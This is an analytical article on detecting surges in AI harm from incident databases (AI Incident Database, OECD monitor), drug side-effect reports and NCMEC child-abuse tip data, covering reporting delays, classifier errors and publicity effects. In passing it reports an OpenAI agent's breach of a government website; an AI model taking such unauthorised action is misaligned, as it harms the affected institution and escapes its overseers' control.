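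By event date, the same 15 incidents run from August 2025 to May 2026. Seven occurred in the nine months from August to April, including two in November and three in December, and eight occurred in May, shortly before the election on 7 June. Under a negative binomial distribution with the same mean and variance as those first nine months, the chance of eight or more incidents in a month is about 1 in 1,800, so an alarm based on event dates would correctly single out May. But it could not have gone off during May, because none of the 15 incidents was in the database yet. At the earliest, it would have gone off a week before the election.

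It is harder to tell whether manipulated media became more common in May. The search started from coverage of the election, and journalists are likely to check more videos during a campaign. The smaller rise in November and December is ambiguous for the same reason, since three of its five incidents involve voters or election news. Both the number of fakes and the effort to find them probably rose with the campaigns.

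Numbers 1487 to 1491 form another block like the Kosovo one. All five concern people who reportedly used ChatGPT before or around violent attacks or killings, in Florida, Finland, Israel and Maine. Four happened between February and May 2025, a year or more before their entry, and the fifth in April 2026. An alarm for chatbots and violence based on entry dates would have counted them as five new cases.

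In the quarter before, Atherton had run concentrated searches of news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and Southeastern Europe. The incidents added included fake Croatian medical advertisements from 2024. Such searches make the database more complete, especially for countries that English-language news rarely covers. They also change the chance that an incident there gets recorded, so counts from before and after the searches are not directly comparable.

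### How long reports take

To estimate how much of a recent count is still missing, one needs the distribution of reporting delays. Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal curve to the delays of driverless-car incidents, which means that the logarithm of the delay follows a normal distribution. With the delay in days, the logarithm has an average of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59. The share of incidents recorded within t days is then

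F(t) = Φ((ln t − 2.84) / 2.59)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Nowcasting, in its simplest form, divides the number recorded so far by this share.

| Days since the event | Share recorded | Multiply the count by |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 59% | 1.71 |
| 90 | 74% | 1.35 |
| 365 | 88% | 1.13 |

Half of the incidents enter the database within 17 days of occurring, but 12 percent take more than a year. If the database holds ten incidents from a particular day 30 days later, the estimated eventual total for that day is about 17.

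These shares apply to events of a single age, but a calendar month contains events from zero to 30 days old. On the last day of the month, an average of only 44 percent of the month's events have been recorded, so the count must be multiplied by almost 2.3 to estimate the total.

The entries from May to July 2026 offer a rough check, although they cover all kinds of incidents. By the end of July the database held 28 events from May. Sixteen of them have numbers above 1512, so editors added them on 31 May or later, and only about 12 (43 percent) were in the database at the end of May. For June, at most five of the 13 events (38 percent) have numbers low enough to have been in the database at the end of the month. Both shares will fall as editors find more incidents from those months, so a correction of 2.3 may be too small.

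The fit is only approximate. The observed delays averaged 170 days, but the fitted curve averages about 490 because it allows for a few delays of many years. Abraham and colleagues left out delays of more than five years, and cutting the curve off there too lowers its average to about 110 days. They correct only the last six months because 95 percent of the observed delays are shorter than that, but on the fitted curve only 82 percent of incidents arrive within six months. For an incident six months old, the multiplier is 1.22 based on the curve and 1.05 based on the observed delays.

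For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median reporting delay is one day, the average is 17 days, and 97.7 percent are reported within four months. Before 2019 the delay was often several years, because people discovered old cases in retrospect. A plausible reason for the shorter recent delays is that deepfakes usually spread in public, where a fact-checker can write about them the next day. A problem with a driverless car may become known only through an investigation or a lawsuit. A single correction for the whole database would therefore inflate the deepfake count and still leave the driverless-car count too low.

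The one-day median probably makes the database look more up to date than it is. Abraham and colleagues measure the delay from the incident to the date of a report. If that is the article's publication date, the median excludes the time before an editor finds the article. One of the Kosovo videos dates from 26 August 2025 but entered the database at least nine months later.

The data's cutoff date creates another bias. The deepfake data stop in September 2025, so they could include an incident from that August only if somebody reported it within a few weeks. A delay distribution fitted only to the incidents already in the database will make recent delays look too short unless the method corrects for the missing slower reports. For example, the data would have missed the fake Croatian advertisements from 2024, which editors added in 2026.

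### Alarms on incomplete counts

An alarm on event dates is slow because the newest months are incomplete, while an alarm on entry dates depends on when editors add incidents. Suppose a category averages ten incidents a month once all of them have been entered, and the alarm goes off when a month's count reaches 19, which has a return period of about 139 months under the Poisson distribution. If 25 incidents occur in one month and are entered with the driverless-car delays, the database holds about 11 of them at the end of that month, close to the average of ten. The count for that month reaches 19 about three months later.

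Multiplying the 11 by 2.3 brings the estimate back to 25 but also multiplies the random variation. In a normal month, six early reports instead of four would raise the estimate from nine to almost 14. In the driverless-car series, more than half of all months have no recorded incident and none has more than four, so nowcasting by multiplication either leaves the latest month at zero or produces a large jump from a single entry.

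A better approach is to leave the count unadjusted and lower the alarm level. If ten incidents are normal for a complete month and 44 percent are in the database by its last day, the expected count on that day is 4.4. Under the Poisson distribution, a count of 11 or more on that day has a return period of about 170 months. An alarm set at 11 would have a better than even chance of going off at the end of the month with 25 incidents, instead of three months later.

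Public health researchers have developed this idea further. *Bayesian Outbreak Detection in the Presence of Reporting Delays* (Salmon, Schumacher and colleagues, 2015) combines a model of past delays with a model of normal counts, so that the alarm compares the reports received so far for a week with the number normally expected by that point. Noufaily and colleagues, who had revised the Farrington method, studied twelve infections in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in *Modelling Reporting Delays for Outbreak Detection in Infectious Disease Data* (2015). They found that the delays had very long tails and changed so much over time that estimates soon went out of date.

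That finding is a reason for caution with AI incidents, where the delays depend on a small number of editors. Suppose the editors work through their backlog faster, and the share of a month's incidents recorded by the end of that month rises from 44 to 80 percent. The expected count then rises from 4.4 to 8, and an alarm still set at 11 rings in about 18 percent of ordinary months, or once every five or six months instead of once every 170 months. Partly for this reason, Abraham and colleagues propose delay models that vary over time, but their own corrections assume stable delays.

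Old snapshots of the database make it possible to compare quarters at the same age without a delay curve, because each roundup shows how many of a quarter's events were in the database when that quarter closed. The February 2026 roundup lists 108 entries, of which 62 describe events from November 2025 to January 2026 and one has no date. The roundup for May to July 2026 includes 56 events from that quarter. Between the two quarters, the total number of entries rose by 37 percent, but the number of events from the quarter itself fell by almost 10 percent. The whole increase came from older incidents, which rose from 45 to 88.

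This comparison removes old cases from the count, but they may still affect it by taking up time that editors could spend on new ones. The cutoff also affects the count, because editors processed several late-July incidents with AI agents after the May-to-July list had closed, and those went into the next roundup. In any case, a fall from 62 to 56 is well within chance variation, so it gives no reason to think that harm decreased. The comparison does, however, remove the apparent surge.

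None of these corrections can recover an incident that never enters the database. This limits nowcasting most where press coverage is patchy, as suggested by the weak match between the database's driverless-car entries and California's mandatory collision reports.

### Counts by category

An alarm for a particular kind of harm needs every incident to have a category, and the categories bring problems of their own. In Atherton's roundups, political influence and misinformation rose from 16 entries between February and April 2026 to 25 between May and July. Fourteen of the 25 are Kosovo incidents. Without them the count is 11, so an apparent rise of more than half becomes a fall of almost a third. (The earlier quarter had gained entries from the Balkan searches as well, so this fall means little.)

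The groups also change between roundups. The May list has one group for failures of AI agents and other software, with seven entries, and another for cybersecurity and malicious use, with five. The August list combines them into one group of 11. That looks like an increase from seven, but the two May groups had 12 entries in total. Atherton presents the groups as an editorial way to organise the list, and they work well for that, but an alarm needs definitions that stay the same.

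The AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT, applies fixed definitions to the whole database. It uses large language models to classify each incident from its reports under several schemes, including type of risk, cause and severity of harm. This is fast enough to keep up with 200 entries a quarter, but the count in each category depends on the model and its instructions.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this method. Two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents under five schemes, then settled their disagreements. Eight language models classified the same incidents, and the researchers compared the results with the experts' settled answers. On severity, cause and broad type of risk, several models agreed with those answers at least as closely as the two experts had initially agreed with each other. On narrower types of risk, the models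 fell short of that level by about one incident.

The models did worst on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. The test scored agreement as 1 if it was perfect and 0 if it was no better than chance. The two experts scored 0.56 with each other, while four of the eight models scored below zero. After the researchers added five clarifications to the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts on all five schemes.

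Part of that improvement may not carry over to other incidents, because the researchers developed the clarifications on the same ten cases they used to test them. Ten cases are also so few that a model that is wrong about one incident in four could plausibly classify them all correctly. MIT plans a larger study and will set aside some expert-reviewed incidents to check the models later.

The experts' agreement on severity was only 0.31, conventionally called "fair", so whether an alarm that counted only severe incidents went off could depend on who had rated them. Models also don't always give the same answer when rerun. Across three runs each on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 was consistent 94 percent of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, 69 percent.

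Small classification errors affect the counts of rare categories most. Suppose editors add 50 incidents a month, and one belongs to a rare category. A model always classifies that one correctly but wrongly adds 4 percent of the other 49 to the category. The category then averages about three incidents a month, two of them errors. With a better model that wrongly adds only 1 percent, the average halves to about 1.5, although the incidents are the same. Searches in an unrelated area can also raise the count. If editors added 15 extra political videos in one month, the older model would add 0.6 errors on average.

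MIT intends to reclassify the entire database with the new model and instructions. That would keep the baseline and the new counts comparable if anyone running an alarm recalculates the baseline from the new labels. Comparing new counts with totals saved under the old labels could cause a false alarm or hide a real cluster.

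## The OECD news monitor: counts that follow press attention

The AI Incident Database depends on editors who decide what to look for. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software instead of editors to search the world's news every day for stories about harm from AI. A single editor's search can't distort the monitor's count the way the Kosovo search distorted the database's, but the monitor's count depends directly on how much journalists write about AI.

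The monitor covers both AI incidents and AI hazards. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

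### From news article to entry

A story goes through six steps before it becomes an entry:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into a cluster, which it calls an event.
2. The OECD retrieves the events that Event Registry has tagged with a concept such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". There are about 1,000 a day.
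3. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, goes through the event summaries and filters out those that seem unrelated to harm. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
4. The same models classify each article in the cluster, and the event takes the most common label. If no article qualifies as an incident or hazard, the event drops out.
5. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and other details from three articles by highly ranked outlets.
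6. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

The fourth step may favor widely covered stories. The OECD's description does not make clear whether articles labelled "unrelated" count in the vote. If the software discards them first, one qualifying article is enough to keep an event. Suppose each article about a harmless event has a 5 percent chance of being mislabelled, independently of the others. An event with one article has a 5 percent chance of being kept, and an event with 20 articles has a 64 percent chance.

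### Speeches, follow-up stories and the volume of news

In the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, publicity alone can produce an entry. Of 20 entries dated 12 to 14 September 2026, nine are hazards, and none of them describes a failure or a near miss. In one, China's minister of state security warns about foreign uses of AI. In others, the UN's human rights chief calls for regulation, 25 Fields Medal winners sign a letter about the future of mathematics, and the head of Anthropic says in a television interview that AI could take over the internet within a year. Two entries dated 12 September cover the same call by AI companies to slow down development, so the merging step evidently failed to combine them.

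These entries are useful for following the debate about AI, but they are a problem for an alarm because a week with several conferences and interviews would look like a more dangerous week.

Counting only incidents removes most of the speeches, but the line between incidents and hazards is unreliable. In its entries for 9 November, the OECD classes a warning from Hyderabad's police commissioner as a hazard on the grounds that no harm has occurred, although the summary describes "significant financial fraud". In an entry for 5 December, it classes a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, although bank staff stopped the scam before the victim lost any money.

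Follow-up stories also add entries, because coverage that appears after the pipeline's four-day window is likely to become a separate event. On 14 September the monitor logged an incident because Iowa had decided how to spend money from a settlement with Meta over harm to teenagers. On 10 November it logged another when Australia announced an AI regulator in response to an OpenAI agent's breach of a government website in June. An alarm would count the June breach in November.

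Even a small number of these repeats greatly shortens the return period of a high count. Suppose entries average ten a month, and nine incidents in ten produce one entry each while the tenth produces six, all in the same month. The variance is then three times the average, which cuts the return period of a 25-entry month from nearly 1,800 years to about five. Repeats that arrive in later months instead make one high month more likely to follow another.

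The third influence is the volume of AI news. About 1,000 events a day go through the classifier, and nearly all of them are unrelated to harm. If the models wrongly admit three of every 1,000, that adds three false entries a day, or six if AI news doubles. More interest in AI also gives journalists a reason to mention it in stories about something else. One entry from the OECD's November list covers a 12-hour outage of Microsoft's email and meeting services. The monitor labelled it an AI incident because the company's AI assistant also went down, even though Microsoft denied that AI had caused the failure.

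### New entries or old ones

In November 2024, the OECD switched from traditional machine learning to language models for classifying stories. A baseline that spans the change therefore mixes counts produced by two methods. The OECD is relabelling the older entries with the new method, which should eventually solve this. But it described the relabelling as "currently" under way in September 2025 and used the same wording in December 2026, so either the work has taken more than a year or nobody has updated the page. Until the relabelling is finished, the count for a month in 2023 may depend on when somebody downloads it.

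The labels may have changed again since. The OECD describes three, but the explanations attached to the September 2026 entries also mention "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". The entries from late March mention only "Complementary Information", which suggests that "Beneficial Use" was added between March and September. A new category can lower the counts of incidents and hazards by taking stories from them, and an analyst can't correct for this without knowing when the category was added. In the same months, the site's description changed from an "automated monitor of incidents and hazards" to an "automated media discourse monitor", which is more accurate.

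The monitor's front page displays a running total. The table compares five copies of it, including the OECD's total from May.

| Newest entry | Total entries | Average added per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2026 | 14,105 | |
| 23 May 2026 | 15,355 | 21.6 |
| 14 September 2026 | 17,629 | 19.9 |
| 14 November 2026 | 19,051 | 23.3 |
| 5 December 2026 | 19,660 | 29.0 |

The total grew by 5,555 in 254 days, or about 22 a day. It is hard to tell how much of this growth is new stories, because the OECD's page gives two rates for new incidents or hazards: around ten a day in a table and 30 a day in a note below it. At ten a day, new stories would account for 2,540 of the increase, and the remainder, more than half, would have to come from older material. At 30 a day, there would be 7,620 new entries, and the OECD must have removed or merged about 2,000 others.

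A secondhand figure falls between the two. Zero Hedge's *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket*, citing a chart by the data company Statista, gives about 50 entries a month in early 2020, over 200 in early 2024 and nearly 500 in January 2026. At the January rate, those 254 days would have produced a little under 4,200 entries. The remaining 1,400 or so could come from growth, backfilling or both.

The fairly even pace makes it less likely that one large batch of old entries was added, but old entries could still have been added gradually. A better test would compare two copies of the full list, taken several months apart, by counting the entries for the same past month, such as March 2026, in each. If the number has not changed, the growth in the total comes from new stories.

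Statista's series has the same weakness. Its figures for early 2024 and January 2026 date from before and after the classifier changed, so the new method could account for some of the 2.5-fold increase. The two figures are comparable only if the OECD has relabelled the 2024 entries.

### Dividing by the volume of AI news

If more AI news produces more entries, an obvious correction is to divide the number of entries by the amount of AI news. The OECD does this on the monitor's front page, with a chart of incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI events. According to the text above the chart, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". The same sentence was there in March, September and December 2026, so it describes a long-run trend and is not much evidence about any recent month. For the count to rise while the share falls, total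 AI news must have grown faster than the incidents.

Dividing by the volume of AI news works well against errors that grow in proportion to it. If AI news and the number of wrongly admitted stories both double, the share of such stories stays the same and the alarm does not go off. Division also helps when rising general interest in AI makes journalists more likely to cover any given incident.

AI news also grows for reasons unrelated to harm, such as product launches, stock prices and mathematical proofs. If the number of real incidents in the news doubled from 10 to 20 a day while the number of AI events tripled from 1,000 to 3,000, the share would fall from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, although twice as many people might be getting hurt. An alarm based on the share would miss this. A falling share therefore can't show that AI has become safer, since the denominator measures press coverage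 of AI, not its use.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If newspapers shift from covering computer chips to covering chatbots that give bad advice, total AI news may not change. The count of such incidents and their share of the total would both rise, even if chatbots are no more harmful than before.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) examines these shifts between subjects by sorting the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that each theme's share of the coverage follows an increasing, intermittent or declining pattern.

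An intermittent theme is the hardest case for a return-period alarm, because long quiet stretches make the baseline low and each new burst of coverage then looks exceptional. A declining theme can also be misleading, because its share can fall while its count stays the same. If 14 themes have 20 entries each and one of them jumps to 100, the share of every other theme falls from 7.1 to 5.6 percent. An alarm for one theme should therefore use the theme's own count and treat the volume of news as a separate variable.

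A regression can do that:

log(expected entries) = a + b × log(AI news events)

Setting b to 1 divides the count by the volume of news, and setting it to 0 leaves the raw count unchanged. Estimating b from past months allows values in between. For example, if entries grew 2.5-fold while AI news tripled, b would be about 0.83. However, this estimate attributes all of the growth in entries to the growth in news. If incidents also became more common over the same years, b will be too high and the alarm will ring too late.

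### Deepfakes and a search index

Abraham and colleagues use a regression of this kind for the 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database, which run from March 2017 to September 2025. They measure attention with Google Trends, an index of how often people search for a term, in this case "deepfake". The model is a negative binomial regression on monthly counts:

log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + a + b × search index

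Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the exposure term needs a substitute. Users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, can mark a project with a star. Abraham and colleagues add up the stars of eight popular deepfake projects and halve each star's weight every 24 months, assuming that old tools fall out of use. Their signal of excess risk is the difference between the actual and expected counts, measured in standard deviations.

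Their search for shifts in the level of this signal found the important one in March 2022. The signal was below its long-run average for the 60 months before that shift and stayed around 0.43 standard deviations above the average for the 43 months after. The raw count was still close to zero in 2022 and surged only in 2023, so the adjusted signal rose about a year before the raw count did.

The step was small. If the signal averages zero over the whole period, as standardised series do, it must have averaged about −0.31 before the break. A move from −0.31 to 0.43 would explain only about 13 percent of the variance, and the rest would be month-to-month movement. No month crossed the two-standard-deviation threshold that Abraham and colleagues use for an outbreak, so an alarm set there would not have gone off in eight and a half years, even during the 2023 surge.

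The paper links the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. Both appeared on GitHub only in 2023, so they can't explain the break, though they may help explain the rise in the raw count.

One possible cause is the exposure measure. If the older projects gained few new stars in 2021 and early 2022, the 24-month half-life would have lowered the exposure index. Two years without new stars would halve the expected number of incidents, so an unchanged number would look like a doubling of risk. One or two extra incidents could also have moved the signal, because the counts were so close to zero.

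Abraham and colleagues checked how much their result depends on the model's settings. They tried half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months, four values for the overdispersion, a range of penalties for adding another break, and different thresholds for the phases. The pattern of a low period followed by a lasting high one held in all of these checks, and the half-life check partly addresses the concern about old stars. But every version uses GitHub stars for exposure and searches for "deepfake" for attention, so an error in either measure would affect them all. The penalty in the main analysis is also the lowest in the range, so a more sensitive search might have found further breaks.

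The name for the later period is less robust. With the full set of six phases, the rules classify it as "endemic mitigated", meaning that something is containing the harm. Abraham and colleagues chose "endemic unmitigated" because nobody has shown that any measure has reduced deepfake risk at a structural level. That choice is reasonable, but it is their judgement rather than a result of the regression.

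They also tested whether policies had reduced the signal. It fell by 1.78 standard deviations after a TikTok policy of August 2020, but stayed the same or rose after broader measures between 2022 and 2024, such as the EU's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. They think this is because a platform can remove videos, whereas an international declaration can't be enforced against anonymous users. Publicity may also have contributed. A summit or a new law gives journalists a reason to write about deepfakes, and a search index for one word may not capture all of that interest.

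General interest in AI was changing at the time. An AI Incident Database analysis of news coverage describes how reports about ChatGPT increased greatly in 2023 and attention spread to other language models, image generators and deepfakes. Someone who read about ChatGPT and then noticed a fake video might report it without searching for "deepfake".

### When incidents cause the publicity

Adjusting for attention assumes that publicity produces reports, but incidents also produce publicity. If a dozen deepfake frauds come to light in one month, more people will search for "deepfake" because of them. Those searches then raise the regression's expected count of incidents, so the cluster no longer stands out.

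Suppose a category has ten incidents a month when its search index is at 20, and each additional point on the index has been associated with about 2.5 percent more incidents. One month there are 25 incidents, and press coverage raises the index to 50. The regression then predicts about 21 incidents. Under a Poisson distribution with that mean, the chance of 25 or more is about 23 percent, compared with 1 in 21,000 if the mean were still ten, so the count would not be unusual.

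The adjusted figure is correct if a documentary came out that month and prompted people to report cases that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but badly wrong if there really were 15 extra frauds. The count and the index are the same in both cases, so no regression on that month's data can distinguish them. Likewise, no month in the deepfake study may have crossed the outbreak line because deepfake incidents never came in bursts, or because adjusting for the search index removed the bursts.

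Databases can also cause publicity. Abraham and colleagues report that a roundup on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* published an article with a headline about fraud "on an industrial scale" and called the blog post a study. Such an article can encourage more people to submit cases, and the OECD's software could log the article as another entry.

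One way to reduce the problem is to use last month's attention, which this month's incidents can't have caused. In the example, the index was still at 20 the month before, so the regression predicts ten incidents and the 25 stand out. If the next month also has 25, the regression predicts 21 and the alarm doesn't go off. With a lagged index, the alarm can therefore detect the start of a cluster but may miss its continuation. The lag also doesn't correct for publicity that brings in reports within the same month, so the documentary would set off a false alarm.

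For an alarm about deepfakes, an analyst could also use the volume of news about other subjects, such as driverless cars, AI in hiring or computer chips. A burst of deepfake frauds should hardly affect that coverage, whereas a general wave of interest in AI would raise it. Counts of other kinds of incidents can serve the same purpose. TIME described an analysis in which reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of harmful interactions between people and chatbots rose. Growing interest in AI as a whole should raise all three, so it can't fully explain the rise in chatbot reports.

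The press may simply have become more interested in chatbots. Adjusting for the volume of general AI news can't correct for publicity about the subject of the alarm, which is often the publicity that matters most. Comparisons with past surges whose cause is known can help, because they show how large the effect of publicity can be and how long it lasts.

The most direct way to check for the effect of publicity is to count separately the incidents reported before it began. Coverage that starts on the twelfth of a month can't have prompted a report made on the fifth. If a category averages ten incidents a month, about 3.7 would normally be reported in the first 11 days. The chance of nine or more in that time is about 1.3 percent, so a count that high would be good evidence that the increase came before the coverage.

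The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure implies, because journalists may have started writing in response to several cases. When there are many categories, journalists will tend to cover those that have just had a high count by chance. An analyst can avoid this by fixing the periods in advance, for example by testing every category each week, and looking at the coverage only afterwards.

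Event dates help show whether a later rise in reports reflects publicity or more frequent harm. If publicity sends people looking through old cases, many of the new entries will describe events from before the coverage. Older incidents produced all of the AI Incident Database's increase between its February and August 2026 roundups, for example. If harm has become more frequent, recent events should make up most of the rise. This comparison requires reliable dates for both events and reports. The OECD's monitor can't supply them while it dates a June breach to the day in November when a government responded to it.

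## Drug side-effect reports and the US child-abuse tip line: surges with a known cause

Drug regulators also have to work out whether a rise in reports comes from more harm or more attention. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of side effects in a database, FAERS. Lakhan (2026) analysed more than 32 million of them in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*. *Adverse events associated with use of immunoglobulin in pediatric patients* explains that anyone can submit a report, including patients, doctors and manufacturers. The drug need not have caused the reported problem.

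About 6 percent of side effects reach the database, according to an estimate cited in *Evaluation of link between COVID-19 adjacent spike in hydroxychloroquine use*. With a share that low, a small change in how often people report has a large effect on the count. If a warning prompts people to report another 3 percent of side effects, the count rises by half, although the drug is no more dangerous. Researchers call this stimulated reporting, or notoriety bias. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists media attention, regulatory warnings and active drug-safety projects among its causes.

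A warning can also delay reports. Manufacturers report a serious side effect within 15 days if the drug's label does not mention it. Once the label does, they report it on a slower, periodic schedule. If the count stays flat after a warning, patients may therefore be reporting more while manufacturers are reporting later.

Researchers can't tell from the reports how often a side effect occurs, so they compare shares instead. Suppose 20 of a drug's 200 reports mention liver damage, compared with 5 percent of the reports on other drugs. The odds are 20 to 180 for this drug and 5 to 95 for the others, which gives an odds ratio of 2.1. Publicity that doubles all reports about the drug leaves the ratio unchanged, but publicity that doubles only the liver damage reports raises it to 4.2. Like dividing AI incidents by AI news, this method can't correct for publicity about the harm in question.

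What the public knew at the time can help show whether publicity caused a surge in reports. Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, became famous during the COVID-19 pandemic, so its use and its publicity rose together. The hydroxychloroquine study examines reports of pemphigus, a blistering skin disease, in people who took the drug. It acknowledges that publicity may have affected reporting, but notes that only one case report, from 2006, had previously linked the drug to pemphigus. Few people would therefore have reported the disease because they had read about the link. Likewise, in an AI incident database, a rise in reports of a type of harm that the press has not covered is less likely to come from publicity.

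Publicity may also change the mix of reports. People already have more reason to report severe harm than minor harm, so extra attention may mostly bring in minor cases. Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues (2015), in *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*, looked for such changes in reports on five drugs that had gone through Japan's period of extra vigilance after launch. They tracked the ratio of serious to non-serious side effects and the delay between a side effect and its report. An incident database that records severity and dates could track both.

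### Modelling a surge that fades

A warning or a major news story has a date, so an alarm can allow for the surge that may follow. A simple model adds a temporary increase to the normal count:

expected count = b + s × 2^(−t/h)

Here b is the normal monthly count, s is the number of extra reports at the start, t is the number of months since the warning, and h is the half-life of the surge.

Suppose b is 10, s is 20 and h is two months. The expected count is 30 at the start, 20 after two months and 15 after four. Under the Poisson distribution, a count of 25 or more would be unremarkable two months after the warning, when it has a 16 percent chance. Four months after the warning, the chance is 1.1 percent, a return period of about 90 months. An alarm that didn't account for the warning would give such a count a return period of 1,800 years at either time.

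An analyst should estimate the half-life from earlier surges and fix it in advance. If the model estimates the surge's size s and half-life h from the same months the alarm is checking, it can fit a real increase in harm as a large, slow-fading surge. The model should also allow s to be zero, since a warning nobody notices produces no extra reports.

### From 67,000 reports to 1.5 million

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they become aware of. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the tip line received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Less than 1 percent came from the public, and just over 300 companies sent the rest. Five companies accounted for more than three quarters of the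 total.

NCMEC began counting reports linked to generative AI separately in 2023. An earlier version of its *Generative AI (GAI)* page gives 4,700 reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) gives figures for the first half of 2024 and of 2025, which can be subtracted from the annual totals to get the second halves.

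| Period | AI-linked reports | From Amazon's AI scanning |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 6,835 | 30,759 in the whole year |
| July to December 2024 | About 60,000 | |
| January to June 2025 | 440,419 | About 380,000 |
| July to December 2025 | About 1.06 million | About 718,000 |

The surge began in the second half of 2024, when AI-linked reports rose almost ninefold, but it became widely known only in July 2025. *The New York Times* then gave a count of 485,000 AI-linked reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet". Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports. NCMEC's own figure, published in September, was lower, at 440,419.

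A Bloomberg investigation revealed the cause in January 2026. *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), the reprint in the Malaysian newspaper *The Star*, explains that Amazon had scanned data gathered for training its AI models and compared it with a database of known abuse material. An Amazon spokesperson said that none of the company's reports concerned AI-generated material. Therefore, at least 78 percent of the reports behind the headline were not about AI-generated material.

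The misunderstanding arose partly from the reporting form, which had a single checkbox for "Generative AI". Companies used it for different things, according to *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* by Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed NCMEC and several companies about the form a year earlier. A company could tick the box for a newly generated image, a text prompt, or an old photograph in a training dataset.

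The figures changed again in April 2026, when Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that its scans had produced 1,098,047 reports in 2025. Human reviewers had since confirmed 4,376 of them, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 as false positives. It had deliberately set a loose threshold for a match to avoid missing anything.

The size of the surge therefore depended on how many files Amazon scanned and how loosely it matched them. Amazon states in its transparency report for 2025 that it scanned billions of files. If it scanned two billion, one false match per 1,800 files would be enough to produce all the retracted reports.

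### The reports from everyone else

Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material and that reports of it were "very low-volume". Figures that NCMEC released two months later, in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), support only part of this. Without Amazon's scans, the 2025 total breaks down as follows:

| Type of report | Number in 2025 |
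|---|---|
| Abuse material found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated material | More than 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to generate material | More than 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering abuse material with AI, without a prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |
| AI's role unclear | More than 133,000 |

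These add up to about 330,000. A later version of NCMEC's page leaves out Amazon's 1.1 million and gives a total of "more than 400,000", with AI's role unclear in over 200,000. Only about 7,000 reports concern users who generated or possessed AI-made material, but reports from companies other than Amazon and from the public still rose steeply. If all 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI account sent in 2024 carried the AI mark, everyone else sent about 36,000 that year and nine to eleven times as many in 2025.

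The later version of the page still gives 67,000 for 2024. The rise from that figure to 400,000 appears sixfold only because Amazon's reports are included in the 67,000 but not in the 400,000.

The 2023 figure is also a poor baseline because NCMEC added an option to mark files as AI-generated only in October of that year. Part of the later growth may come from companies learning to use it. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) nevertheless repeats a calculation by the child-safety institute Childlight that reports rose by more than 8,400 percent from 2023 to 2025. Childlight cautions that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge in AI-generated material.

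NCMEC's staff keep a second count, of images and videos that they themselves classify as AI-generated. They identified more than 158,000 between January 2023 and December 2025, while companies marked only about 11,000. Amazon's reports did not include the files, so they could not have raised this count. The count also depends on how many files the staff have time to examine.

### Partial figures for 2026

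The counts available for 2026 cover particular companies and one state. In xAI's reply to Grassley, Fernández (2026) gives more than 135,000 reports for 2025 and more than 127,000 for 2026 by 22 April. The daily average rose from about 370 to about 1,130. These figures cover all of xAI's reports, whether or not they involve AI.

Some of the 2026 reports may be repeats. NCMEC had told xAI that its reports lacked detail, and by 10 January xAI had resubmitted reports for 28,255 users. If the 2026 figure includes one resubmitted report for each of these users, there were about 880 new reports a day, still more than twice the rate for 2025.

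Georgia state investigators received 448 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first three months of 2026, according to *Sen. Ossoff Investigating the Risks to Children from AI*, from Sen. Jon Ossoff's office. They received 202 in all of 2025, or about 50 a quarter, so the increase would have set off almost any alarm.

More complete reports could explain part of the rise. NCMEC can refer a report to a state only if it includes enough location information. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, NCMEC originally considered more than 90 percent of xAI's 2025 reports impossible to act on because they contained too little information about the user. xAI has since added location information to most of its reports. Georgia's count could therefore rise even if the national count stayed the same. Splitting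 the 448 reports by company would show whether xAI accounts for much of the increase.

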